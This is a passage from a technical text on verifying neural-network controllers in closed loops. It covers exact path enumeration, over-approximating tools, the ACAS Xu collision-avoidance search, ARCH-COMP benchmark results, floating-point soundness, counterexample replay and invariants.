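Running the exact analysis on smaller copies of the start set gives a better estimate. Suppose a convex start set in the plane is scaled by a factor $s$. The number of pieces in one layer is one, plus the number of lines that cross the set, plus the number of points inside it where two lines meet. The number of lines shrinks roughly in proportion to $s$ and the number of meeting points in proportion to $s^2$, so the count should be close to $1+as+bs^2$. If the analysis finds 10 pieces at quarter size and 27 at half size, then $a=20$ and $b=64$,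 which predicts 85 pieces at full size. With $d$ uncertain directions, the fitted polynomial would have degree $d$. The estimate can be wrong if the lines are denser in a part of the start set that the smaller copies miss, so trying copies in several places is useful.

The trial should cover the whole horizon, because a shorter one can be a poor guide to the full running time. In the braking study by Tran and colleagues, the exact analysis took 12.5 seconds for five steps, 32.2 seconds for ten and 831 seconds for 50. If the time per step had stayed as it was over the first five, 50 steps would have taken about two minutes. If the total had kept growing by the same factor every five steps, they would have taken about 17 hours.

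### A thousand paths from two neurons

The number of neurons alone does not determine the number of paths. Take a plant that simply adopts the command as its next state, with a controller that has two neurons:

$$x_{k+1}=u_k,\qquad u_k=1-2\max(0,x_k)-2\max(0,-x_k),\qquad -1\le x_0\le1 .$$

The two neurons together compute $1-2|x_k|$. The next state is $1+2x$ on the left half of the interval and $1-2x$ on the right half, and both range from $-1$ to $1$. Each half therefore maps onto the full interval and splits again at the next step. After $k$ steps there are $2^k$ paths, which is 1,024 after ten steps and about $10^{15}$ after fifty, although the reachable set is always $[-1,1]$.

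Paths multiply here because the loop stretches every piece to twice its width, so each piece reaches the switching point again. Paths tend not to multiply in a loop that contracts its states, because small pieces are less likely to cross a switching boundary. Even a controller with thousands of neurons may have a single path if none of them switches within the reachable states.

The example also shows why short trials can mislead. A start interval one hundredth as wide as the original needs six or seven steps to stretch to full width, so a five-step trial might find only one path.

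Merging removes the growth in this example. When the union of several pieces is convex, a program can replace them with that union without adding any states. The two pieces after the first step are both $[-1,1]$, so the program keeps one. It computes 20 pieces over ten steps instead of 2,046. A non-convex union, like the slow car's arrowhead, has to stay in separate pieces. Checking whether a union is convex is easy for intervals, but in many dimensions it generally requires the faces of the polytopes, which methods based on star sets avoid computing.

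Like taking a hull, exact merging loses the link to the starting states. Suppose $x\ge0.9$ is unsafe at step 10. If the program has stored the earlier sets, it can still recover one counterexample by working back a step at a time, because every state in an exact reachable set has a predecessor in the previous set. For example, 1 comes from 0, 0 from 0.5, and 0.5 from 0.25. But the starting states that lead to $x\ge0.9$ form 512 separate intervals, so finding all of them brings back the exponential growth.

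### Dividing the start set

The simplest way to handle a high path count is to divide the start set and analyse the parts on different processors. Every result stays exact, and each part keeps its link to the starting states, but the total work does not fall. If the doubling loop's start interval is cut into 1,024 equal parts, each part follows one path for ten steps, so there are still 1,024 paths to analyse. A badly placed cut adds work because it splits a piece that the network would not have split.

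Division helps over-approximating tools more, because their enclosures also become tighter on smaller sets. But the number of parts grows quickly with the dimension. Halving a box along each of twelve axes produces 4,096 boxes. In a yearly comparison of verification tools described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), CROWN-Reach cut only four of the twelve dimensions of a quadrotor's start set, but this still produced 1,024 boxes, and the proof took 58 minutes.

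### Approximating first and splitting later

A program can also postpone the splits. Suppose a neuron's input $z$ ranges from $l<0$ to $h>0$. Instead of splitting the set, the program lets the output $y$ take any value in the triangle

$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le\frac{h(z-l)}{h-l}.$$

This adds one coefficient to the star without splitting it. As in branch and bound, the program splits on a neuron only if the enlarged set contains an unsafe state.

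The slow car with a single neuron shows both outcomes. The neuron's input $z=v-d+1$ runs from $-1$ to $1$, and the acceleration is $-2y$. If the triangle replaces the split, the next states fill a quadrilateral with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, which has area 2, compared with 1 for the exact arrowhead. If the unsafe states are those with $d\le-0.1$, one linear program proves the step safe, because the smallest distance in the quadrilateral is 0.

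Suppose the car must not slow to 0.3 m/s or less while it is at least 0.8 m away. The corner $(1,0)$ violates this rule, so the program has to split the set. Both halves are then exact, and neither contains an unsafe state.

The verifier nnenum, which Bak presented in 2021, works this way for a single pass through a network. The method is still complete, because splitting on every undecided neuron reduces it to path enumeration. In the worst case it is slower than enumeration, because it also spends time on approximations that fail. It checks one safety property and does not usually compute the exact reachable set, so a new unsafe region may require new splits. The program also has to check any apparent violation by running the real loop from the corresponding starting state.

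### Keeping one approximate set per step

Many closed-loop tools keep a single enclosure per step instead of listing the paths. This keeps the number of sets constant, but the errors can compound over the horizon.

*Reach-SDP* describes each ReLU $y=\max(0,z)$ by the conditions $y\ge0$, $y\ge z$ and $y^2=yz$. It adds inequalities that compare pairs of neurons, multiplies all of these by weights, and sums them into one quadratic inequality. A semidefinite program, which optimises over matrices without negative eigenvalues, chooses the weights that give the tightest half-space in a given direction. Half-spaces in several directions intersect to form a polytope, which can be larger than the true reachable set because the weighted sum is weaker than the separate conditions. The user must choose the directions in advance, which is difficult in high dimensions, so the method can use ellipsoids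 there instead.

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022), in *ReachLipBnB*, use a bound $L$ on how fast the next state can change in a given direction as the current state changes. If the next state's value in that direction is $f(c)$ at the centre $c$ of a box, then anywhere in the box it differs from $f(c)$ by at most $L$ times half the box's diagonal. The program divides boxes and discards those that cannot contain the extreme value, until it has found that value to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. It then encloses the next states in a box rotated to fit simulated runs.

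On the doubling loop, this idea would give the exact range after a single division. The left half has its centre at $-0.5$, where the next state is 0, and extends 0.5 to either side. Since the slope is at most 2, the next state lies between $-1$ and $1$. The right half gives the same range, so the enclosure is $[-1,1]$ at every step. But a smaller $\varepsilon$ does not make the method exact in general, because it still encloses the states at each step in a box.

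The tool CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can be curved and non-convex because their coefficients can be multiplied together and raised to powers. For example, the points $(\alpha,\alpha^2)$ with $-1\le\alpha\le1$ form an arc of a parabola. Polynomial zonotopes therefore suit nonlinear plants better than star sets with linear predicates, although CORA still has to over-approximate the network's outputs.

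An engineer can also look for a region that contains every starting state and no unsafe states, and that the loop never leaves. Proving that the loop stays inside requires analyzing only one step from the region, so the paths don't multiply over time. Ferlez and Shoukry show that their algorithm can check such a region for a linear plant. But a suitable region is hard to find, and a failed check does not prove that the system is unsafe.

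### Training a controller that is easier to verify

If the controller is not yet final, retraining it may help more than a better algorithm. For path enumeration, the aim would be a network with few switching boundaries among the states the loop visits. The retrained controller may perform worse and needs testing again.

In one benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe, a robot has to reach a goal without touching an obstacle. The benchmark includes two controllers with the same architecture: an ordinary one trained with standard reinforcement learning, and a robust one trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA verified the ordinary controller in 412 seconds and the robust one in 2.3 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed 640 boxes for the ordinary controller and 25 for the robust one.

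Entesari and colleagues trained a controller whose output changes more slowly with its input. At their finest tolerance, this reduced the number of boxes from about 8,800 to 2,900, but the running time fell only from 1.5 to 1.2 seconds. Such training may also reduce the number of paths, but neither experiment counted affine pieces.

### Is exact analysis prohibitive even for simple systems?

Entesari and colleagues justify approximation by arguing that exact reachable sets are computationally prohibitive "even for simple dynamical systems". They cite a paper on whether reachability is decidable for linear systems. Their claim has to be about running time, though, because decidability is not the obstacle over a fixed horizon.

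*Reach-SDP* calls exact sets intractable in general, but it plots them next to its own enclosures for a test case, the double integrator, over six steps. The controller in that test has hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons. The paper doesn't state how long the exact sets took to compute. For a similar controller with 12 neurons, Ortiz and colleagues needed only eight polytopes after five steps.

The running times support the same conclusion. For five steps, Entesari and colleagues report between 1.0 and 1.5 seconds for their method, depending on the tolerance, and 2.0 seconds for Reach-SDP. Zhang and colleagues took less than 0.6 seconds to build five exact backward sets for a controller with layers of 10 and 5 neurons and prove it safe. This shows that exact analysis is practical for this system, but not that it is faster, because Zhang and colleagues used a different computer, separately trained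 weights and a different safety question.

The claim is correct as a warning about the worst case. The doubling loop is about as simple as a neural control system can be, yet listing its paths is infeasible after fifty steps. A trial run can show whether a particular system behaves like the double integrator or the doubling loop.

### Rounding the inputs: collision avoidance for aircraft

Another way to avoid enumerating the network's paths is to round its inputs. If the controller only receives values from a finite grid, the analysis can run the network once for each grid value and treat it as a lookup table. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) uses this method to check whether the ACAS Xu networks keep two aircraft apart.

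The model's assumptions favour the system. The other aircraft (the intruder) flies straight at constant speed. The aircraft carrying the system (the ownship) also keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory exactly and immediately. The sensors are perfect. Each second, the system chooses between no turn, a weak left or right turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn of 3 degrees per second. A violation is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. The model checks for this once a second.

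The aircraft's motion allows exact computation. Its velocity components involve the sine and cosine of the heading, but if the components themselves are state variables, a turn at a constant rate $c$ gives

$$\dot x=v^x,\qquad \dot y=v^y,\qquad \dot v^x=-c\,v^y,\qquad \dot v^y=c\,v^x .$$

These equations are linear for each of the five advisories. The networks' inputs make exact analysis difficult because they are the distance between the aircraft and the angles between their positions and headings, which take square roots and arctangents to compute. Bak and Tran remove this difficulty by rounding the relative position, the heading and the two speeds before they compute the inputs, so that the network gives the same command for every state in a grid cell.

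They search backwards from the collisions, which occupy a much smaller part of the state space than the possible starts. At the moment of collision, they place the intruder at the origin, flying east. This loses no generality, because the advisories depend only on relative positions and headings. On their coarsest grid, the collisions fall into 1,267,200 groups:

$$4\text{ positions}\times11\text{ and }12\text{ speeds}\times240\text{ headings}\times5\text{ advisories}\times2\text{ vertical cases.}$$

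In one vertical case, the aircraft stay at the same altitude. In the other, the time until they lose vertical separation decreases by one second per step.

For each group, the program takes these steps:

1. It applies the inverse of the plant's one-second update to get the states one second earlier.
2. It runs the networks that could have been active on every grid cell that overlaps these states.
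3. It keeps the cells where the network gives the advisory that leads to the collision. If every cell qualifies, the set stays whole. Otherwise the program splits it along the cell boundaries.
4. It repeats the process until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range and counts as a valid start.

If no group leads back to a valid starting state, the system with rounded inputs is safe. If one does, the program picks a starting state and runs the original, unrounded system from it. If that run is safe, the program halves the grid spacings in turn and searches again.

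Bak and Tran prove that, as the grid is refined, the search eventually finds the original system's failures unless the rounded system is found to be safe first. Suppose every starting state in a small ball receives the same advisories and ends in a collision. The plant's updates are invertible, so they map this ball to an ellipsoid with positive volume among the collision states. On a fine enough grid, some group lies entirely inside the ellipsoid, and any starting state that the search finds from that group lies in the original ball.

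They describe the backward computation as exact for the rounded system. However, the polygons covering each range of headings and speeds are slightly larger than the curved regions they replace, so replaying the result is an important check.

The first search covered all speeds and usually found a violation within a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. The original networks produced a near mid-air collision from the same starting states. In one case, the ownship was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. In another, a slow ownship began turning as soon as the intruder came into range but could not get clear in time. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer detection range might prevent this collision.

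A third violation involved an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. The two values describe the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of its input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

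Random simulation rarely found such cases. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations with the aircraft at the same altitude and another 150 million with changing vertical separation. On average, they found about 17 violations per 1.5 million simulations in the first setting and 0.07 in the second. With changing vertical separation, the fastest ownship in any violation found by simulation flew at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a violation at 964 feet per second.

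The method also proved that the rounded system is safe for a limited range of ownship speeds, 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof involved 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It applies to the original networks only if the finished system also rounds its inputs. An engineer could build it that way, probably with a small loss of performance.

Rounding works for networks of any type or size, because the analysis only has to run the network. But the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method suits controllers with only a few inputs. Rounding can be much faster than analysing the networks as sets. An earlier study of a simplified collision-avoidance system with fixed speeds took 227 processor-hours. Bak and Tran analysed the larger networks at the same speeds in 61 seconds, which is at most about two processor-hours on their server. However, the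 earlier method could allow for sensor errors and pilot delay, while Bak and Tran's did not.

Other researchers have analysed the closed loop forwards with star sets, in NNV and nnenum, but only from small sets of starts.

### What current tools can solve

The ARCH-COMP comparison, unlike VNN-COMP, tests tools on complete control loops. The 2025 and 2026 editions used the same 12 benchmarks and the same type of server. Sasaki and colleagues report 2026 results for four tools, all of which over-approximate. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) also includes NNV, which did not take part in 2026. The table gives each proof time in seconds, and a dash means the tool did not prove the full benchmark.

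| Benchmark | CORA, 2026 | CROWN-Reach, 2026 | JuliaReach, 2026 | NNV, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 26.8 |
| Cart with a rotating weight, ReLU controller | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 | 25.0 |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 99.5 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | – | 67.3 | 825 | – |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | – |
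| Quadrotor | 33.4 | 3,466 | – | – |
| Robot navigation, ordinary controller | 412 | 135 | – | – |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 | 405 |
| Spacecraft docking | – | – | – | – |
| Cart and pole | – | – | – | – |

The fourth tool of 2026, immrax, solves a different problem because it lets the controller update its command continuously instead of at fixed intervals. This can change the verdict, as it does for the single pendulum, which meets its specification with a sampled controller but violates it with a continuous one.

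The quadrotor example shows how much the choice of set can matter. CORA enclosed the quadrotor's motion without dividing the start set and finished in 33 seconds, about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach. JuliaReach succeeded only for a start set one hundredth as wide in each uncertain direction.

Both unsolved benchmarks have small controllers. The docking problem has a linear plant, but its speed limit is a nonlinear function of the distance between the spacecraft. The cart and pole need a new command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. CORA solved this benchmark only after reducing the start set to 40% of its original width in each direction. The results barely changed between 2025 and 2026, apart from faster times for JuliaReach.

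None of these proofs is known to be exact. NNV can compute exact sets for ReLU networks, but Manzanas Lopez and colleagues do not state which mode they used, and they say over-approximation is why NNV left some benchmarks unsolved. Every benchmark in the table has a nonlinear plant or a controller with tanh neurons, so the reachable sets are generally not polyhedral.

The remaining benchmarks include an airplane and a second double-pendulum controller, both of which violate their specifications. Several tools showed this with a single run from a corner of the start set.

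VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tells a pilot to climb or descend, is the one benchmark that allows an exact answer. It works in discrete time, its plant is piecewise affine, and its nine ReLU networks each have five layers of 20 neurons. After most advisories, the pilot may choose among three accelerations, which gives up to $3^{10}=59{,}049$ sequences over ten steps. The tools avoided this growth by fixing the choice in advance, always taking either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

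Under these simplifications, CORA and CROWN-Reach settled every case in less than half a second. For three of the four starting climb rates, they found a violation under at least one of the two rules. The pilot is allowed to make those choices, so the violation also exists in the original problem. For the fourth, $-19.5$ feet per second, both rules are safe, but this does not prove that every mixture of choices is safe.

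An exact analysis of that case looks feasible. Only the starting altitude is uncertain, within a four-foot range, so each layer of 20 neurons can split a piece into at most 21 smaller pieces. The program could also merge pieces with the same climb rate and previous advisory when their altitude ranges overlap.

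## What a finished run proves and how to check it

An exact run returns one of two verdicts about the mathematical model. "Safe" means that the state is outside the unsafe set $U$ at times $0, h, 2h, \dots, Kh$ for every initial state in $X_0$ and every sequence of allowed disturbances that stay constant within each step. "Unsafe" means that at least one such initial state and disturbance sequence put the state in $U$ at one of these times.

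An engineer can check an "unsafe" verdict by replaying one run. A "safe" verdict covers infinitely many runs, and it may not hold for the real system for several reasons. The state can enter $U$ between two samples, disturbances can change within a step, and both the analysis and the deployed controller round their numbers. The system may also run past the horizon, and the plant's equations are only approximately right. An engineer can address several of these problems by bounding the difference between the model and the real system and adding it to the model as another disturbance.

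### Between samples

Take an oscillator with a controller that pushes back when $x$ rises above 1:

$$\dot x=y,\qquad \dot y=-x+u,\qquad u=-\max(0,\,x-1).$$

The controller reads $x$ and holds its command for $\pi/2$, a quarter turn. The initial states have $x$ and $y$ between 0.9 and 1, and a state is unsafe if $x\ge1.2$. While $u=0$, the initial state $(x_0,y_0)$ moves to $(y_0,-x_0)$, then to $(-x_0,-y_0)$, then to $(-y_0,x_0)$, and back to $(x_0,y_0)$. At these instants $x$ never exceeds 1, so the neuron never switches on. The exact analysis follows a single path and finds the system safe over any horizon.

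But halfway through the first step, $x=(x_0+y_0)/\sqrt2$, which is at least 1.27. Every initial state leads into the unsafe region, and the controller never reacts because it never measures $x$ above 1.

The simplest remedy is to check the plant more often than the controller acts. At time $s$ after the start of a step, a state $c+V\alpha$ with the command $c'+V'\alpha$ has moved to

$$e^{As}(c+V\alpha)+G(A,s)B\,(c'+V'\alpha).$$

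This is affine in $\alpha$, so each added set is exact for its instant. At the midpoint, $x$ ranges from 1.27 to 1.41, and the check returns a true counterexample. But a finite grid can miss a short violation. If the unsafe states were those with $x\ge1.4$, $x$ would be at most 1.37 at one third and two thirds of the step, and checks there would miss the peak between them. Repeatedly halving the step at least keeps every instant from the coarser grids.

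Hylaa uses one step length for both the checks and the inputs. A shorter step therefore also lets the inputs change more often, so runs with different step lengths solve slightly different problems.

To cover every instant, the program has to enlarge the sets, which makes them over-approximations. *Reachability Analysis of Large Linear Systems with Uncertain Inputs* (Althoff, 2017) describes the usual construction. It takes the convex hull of the sets at both ends of an interval, which would be enough if the states moved in straight lines. It then adds one set to account for the curvature of the paths and another for the inputs.

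Over an interval of length $\delta$, the oscillator's $x$ differs from the straight line between its end values by at most the curvature term, which is $\delta^2/8$ times the largest value of $|\ddot x|$. Here $|\ddot x|=|x|\le\sqrt2$, so over a quarter turn the difference is at most 0.436. Since $x$ is at most 1 at the samples, it is at most 1.436 at all times. This proves the system safe if the unsafe region begins at 1.5. If it begins at 1.42, the system is still safe, because $x$ peaks at 1.414, but the bound is too loose to prove it. Dividing each step into 16 intervals lowers the bound to 1.416, which proves the system safe in this case too.

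Only the safety check needs the enlarged sets. The next step can start from the exact set at the sampling instant, so the enlargement does not build up over the horizon.

### Disturbances that change within a step

Althoff criticized the version of star-based analysis that existed before Bak and Duggirala added inputs. He wrote that it "cannot consider uncertain time-varying inputs" and "requires a formally verified solver for linear ...". The extension answers the first criticism only in part, because its inputs can change from one step to the next but not within a step.

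This is enough for the controller's own command, because a digital controller holds its output constant between updates. But a gust of wind can change between updates. Althoff points out that sensor noise and disturbances usually follow no pattern, so a proof has to allow for arbitrary changes.

Suppose a mass starts at rest and wind accelerates it at $w$ for one second, with $w$ between $-1$ and $1$ m/s². If $w$ is constant, the mass ends at position $w/2$ with velocity $w$. If the wind instead blows at full strength one way for half a second and the other way for the other half, the mass ends at rest 0.25 m from where it started, a state that no constant wind can produce.

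An engineer can detect the problem by simulating disturbances that change faster than the step and checking whether any run leaves the computed sets. To repair the proof, write the final position as $p=v/2+e$, where $v$ is the final velocity. For any wind $w(s)$,

$$e=\int_0^1\big(\tfrac12-s\big)\,w(s)\,ds,\qquad\text{so}\qquad |e|\le\tfrac14 .$$

The analysis can therefore replace the wind with two independent disturbances in each step, $v$ between $-1$ and $1$ and $e$ between $-0.25$ and $0.25$. These cover every possible gust, and star sets can represent them. The result is slightly too large because it includes combinations the real wind cannot produce, such as $v=1$ with $e=0.25$. Only a constant wind gives $v=1$, and then $e=0$.

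If the analysis lets the wind change at more instants within a step, any violation it finds is real, but a "safe" result still doesn't cover every possible gust. Althoff's method uses zonotopes to enclose the effect of arbitrary inputs directly, and it handles several thousand state variables.

### Rounding in the analysis

Althoff's second criticism could refer to the program that solves the plant's differential equations or to the LP solver. A proof depends on both. Bak and Duggirala acknowledge that their simulations and LP solver use floating-point numbers, and that errors may accumulate.

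Rounding errors in the plant's matrices are easier to handle. If the computed matrix differs from $e^{Ah}$ by at most $\eta$ in norm, and no reachable state has a norm above $r$, the rounding shifts the next state by at most $\eta r$. The analysis can include this shift as a disturbance.

LP solvers accept solutions that violate a constraint by a small tolerance, often around $10^{-6}$. They may therefore report an empty set as non-empty, or a neuron as never on when it is on for a thin sliver of states. With a ReLU, losing such a sliver usually does little harm, because the neuron's two formulas give nearly the same output near the switching point. The loss matters more for a controller that picks the command with the largest output, because the missing sliver may be the only place where the controller gives a particular command. To avoid losing slivers, a program can split the set whenever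 a bound lies within the tolerance of zero.

One can also recheck the solver's answers in exact arithmetic. Suppose the solver claims that no $\alpha$ satisfies $C\alpha\le q$. A Farkas certificate, as Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, defines it, is a vector $y$ of fractions with

$$y\ge0,\qquad y^{\mathsf T}C=0,\qquad y^{\mathsf T}q<0 .$$

Multiplying each inequality by its entry in $y$ and adding the results gives $0\le y^{\mathsf T}q$, which is false, so no $\alpha$ can satisfy all the inequalities. For the slow car that braked at a constant 1 m/s², reaching $d\le-0.1$ required $\alpha_1-\alpha_2\le-1.1$, with both coefficients between 0 and 1. Adding this inequality to $-\alpha_1\le0$ and $\alpha_2\le1$ gives $0\le-0.1$. The certificate $y$ has a 1 for each of these three inequalities and a 0 for the others.

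A similar sum proves that a neuron's input keeps one sign throughout a region. In the controller with two hidden neurons, neuron 1 is off where $-\alpha_1+\alpha_2\le0$. Adding $\alpha_2\le1$ gives $-\alpha_1+2\alpha_2\le1$, so $z_2\le-0.5$ and neuron 2 is off there too.

The solver also rounds its multipliers, so $y^{\mathsf T}C$ may be a small vector $\rho$ instead of zero. If every coefficient has known bounds, the proof still holds as long as the smallest value of $\rho^{\mathsf T}\alpha$ within those bounds exceeds $y^{\mathsf T}q$.

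Gokavarapu shows that with $d$ coefficients, at most $d+1$ entries of $y$ need to be nonzero. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check a certificate grows only linearly with the number of nonzero entries in the constraint matrix and the length of the fractions. The result doesn't depend on the solver's tolerances.

A complete proof of safety from path enumeration needs a certificate for every piece that misses the unsafe set and for every neuron the program did not split. The checker must also confirm that the two halves of each split cover the whole set. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recommends such proofs because verifiers are usually too complex to verify directly, while a small checker is simple enough. It also notes that Marabou's built-in checker itself uses floating-point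 arithmetic.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote that checker with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. They proved the central use of the Farkas lemma correct and showed that the ReLU splits cover all cases, but left proving the whole program for later work. They tested it on 90 safe queries about a robot's navigation network. The original checker took about 0.05 seconds per proof on average and the new one about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose to make the proofs easier.

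The experiment used single networks. The same kind of certificate should work for a closed loop, since $K$ steps of the loop form one deep ReLU network, but the number of certificates grows with the number of pieces.

### Rounding in the deployed controller

Even a checked proof applies only to a network that computes with real numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that running the verifier in full precision does not fix this, because the deployed network still rounds. For example, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The result also depends on the order of operations, which can vary from run to run on parallel hardware.

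Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of arithmetic operations and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound the outputs of the deployed versions. A controller that an engineer trained themselves is unlikely to contain such a backdoor, but one from an outside supplier could.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) measured how much ordinary rounding matters for image classifiers. The tested certifier computes in exact arithmetic and guarantees that small changes to an image leave its classification unchanged. Murray searched for false guarantees on three normally trained single-precision networks and found them only for changes between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$ in size, far too small to matter. The search found none at the usual sizes, between 0.141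 and 0.3.

Murray then added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of one network and cancelled its effect in the output layer. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier's assessment did not change. But for 24 of the 9,549 certified images, the search now found an image within the guaranteed distance that the network classified differently. Large intermediate values that cancel are therefore a warning sign that a reviewer can look for in the weights.

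Murray addresses this by finding a bound $\varepsilon$ on the difference between the rounded and exact outputs over a whole region of inputs. In a control loop, this difference acts as an additional disturbance that enters the plant through $B$. If the controller instead picks the command with the largest output, the analysis should allow both commands wherever their outputs differ by at most $2\varepsilon$.

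Verifying the floating-point code directly would avoid the separate bound, but current tools struggle with it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports tests of general software verifiers on 912 problems. In the basic configuration, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones.

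### Replaying a counterexample

When the analysis reports "unsafe", the LP solution contains coefficients for the starting state and every disturbance. An engineer can replay the run as follows:

1. Compute the start and the disturbances from the coefficients, and check without any tolerance that they lie in the allowed sets.
2. Simulate the plant with an accurate differential-equation solver that does not reuse the matrices from the analysis.
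3. At each sampling instant, run the deployed controller code on the simulated state and hold its command until the next one.
4. Compare each simulated state with the predicted one, and check whether the run enters $U$.

A replay can miss $U$ even when the analysis has no bug, because some loops magnify rounding errors. If a loop doubles small differences at every step, an error of $10^{-16}$ grows to more than $10^{-5}$ in 37 steps. The counterexample may also lie on the edge of $U$. In that case the engineer can solve another LP to find the run that goes deepest into $U$ and replay that instead.

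For plants without a neural controller, Hylaa automates the replay by writing a Python script that simulates the counterexample with high accuracy. Bak and Duggirala used it on a space-station plant, a model of the Russian service module with 271 state variables. Hylaa found a violation at 13.71 seconds, after 2,742 steps. The simulation confirmed the violation, and its final state differed from Hylaa's prediction by $8.5\times10^{-6}$. Across all nine of their benchmark plants, the difference ranged from $1.5\times10^{-8}$ to $2\times10^{-5}$.

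Random testing would have been unlikely to find this run. Bak and Duggirala gave the same model to S-TaLiRo, a tool that searches for violations by steering simulations towards the unsafe region. It ran 2,000 simulations in 4.5 hours and found no violation. Trying every combination of extreme starting values and inputs would take about $3.5\times10^{2557}$ simulations.

These replays are good evidence that Hylaa's "unsafe" verdicts are right, but they support its "safe" verdicts only indirectly, because they can't reveal a violation the tool missed.

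The no-tolerance rule in step 1 excludes counterexamples that start just outside the start set. Suppose the start set is $[-1,1]$ and only starts above $x=1$ lead to a violation. The system is safe, but a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ would accept a "counterexample" that starts at 1.0001. Ladner and colleagues report that earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed such tolerances, so in principle two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of one program. If the output meets the unsafe condition only to within $10^{-4}$, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof of safety.

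### Past the horizon

A proof for 50 steps covers only those 50 steps. No algorithm can decide safety over an unlimited horizon for every loop, but a proof extends to all later steps once the reachable sets stop adding new states. The easiest case to test is when a set $R_k$ lies inside the start set $R_0$. Then $R_{k+1}$ lies inside $R_1$, and so on, so only the sets up to step $k-1$ need to be safe. This argument works only if the plant, controller and disturbance set are the same at every step.

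For example, let

$$p_{k+1}=v_k,\qquad v_{k+1}=u_k=-0.5\,p_k,\qquad |p_0|\le1,\quad |v_0|\le2 .$$

Two ReLU neurons can compute this command. After one step, $|p|\le2$ and $|v|\le0.5$, a region that is not contained in the start set. After two steps, $|p|\le0.5$ and $|v|\le1$, so every state is back inside the start set. If the unsafe states are those with $|p|\ge3$, checking that $R_0$ and $R_1$ contain none of them therefore proves the system safe for all time.

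When the start set is a box, this test takes two LPs per state variable for each piece. Testing whether a new set lies inside the union of all earlier sets is more general but harder, because a piece can lie inside the union without lying inside any one of those sets.

Exact sets may never pass either test. The loop $x_{k+1}=0.5x_k+1$ takes 0 to 1, then 1.5, 1.75 and so on. Each state is new, although none reaches 2. The loop maps the interval $[0,2]$ into $[1,2]$, so a state that starts in $[0,2]$ always stays there. A region that the loop never leaves is called an invariant. It can include states that the system never reaches, so a deliberately loose set can prove a bound for all future steps here even though the exact sets never pass the tests.

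In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) search for invariants using polyhedra whose faces point in directions the user chooses. Their program stops with a proof when the newest set passes the union test and no set so far contains an unsafe state.

In the cruise-control example, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 m/s. Boxes were so loose that they included a collision. Octagons bounded the distance between the cars, but they also bounded the cars' positions, which keep growing, so no set ever lay inside the earlier ones. Using only directions that measured distance, relative speed and acceleration avoided both problems. An exact analysis can benefit similarly by using the distance as a state variable and dropping the absolute positions.

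Bacci and colleagues proved 20 of 22 cruise controllers safe within five minutes each, finding the invariant after 467 steps on average. When they added sensor errors of up to 0.05, they proved only 5 of the 22 safe. The other 17 may still be safe, because the polyhedra over-approximate the reachable states and each run had a time limit. The results therefore don't establish their conclusion that only a small fraction of the controllers remain safe.

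A person can also find the invariant and prove it by hand, leaving only one question about the network to a verifier. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, do this for a car in a crosswind. With position $p$, sideways velocity $v$ and wind $w$,

$$p_{k+1}=p_k+v_k+w_{k+1},\qquad v_{k+1}=v_k+u_{k+1}.$$

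The wind changes by at most 1 per step. The network computes $u_{k+1}$ from the last two sensor readings, $s_{k+1}$ and $s_k$, each of which is off by at most 0.25. The verifier has to show that whenever both readings lie between $-3.25$ and $3.25$,

$$|u_{k+1}+2s_{k+1}-s_k|<1.25 .$$

Call the expression inside the bars $r$ and the sensor errors $\varepsilon_k$. Substituting into the car's equations gives

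$$p_{k+2}=(w_{k+2}-w_{k+1})-2\varepsilon_{k+1}+\varepsilon_k+r,$$

which is less than $1+0.5+0.25+1.25=3$ in absolute value. If two successive positions lie within 3 units of the centre, so does the next, and induction covers all later steps.

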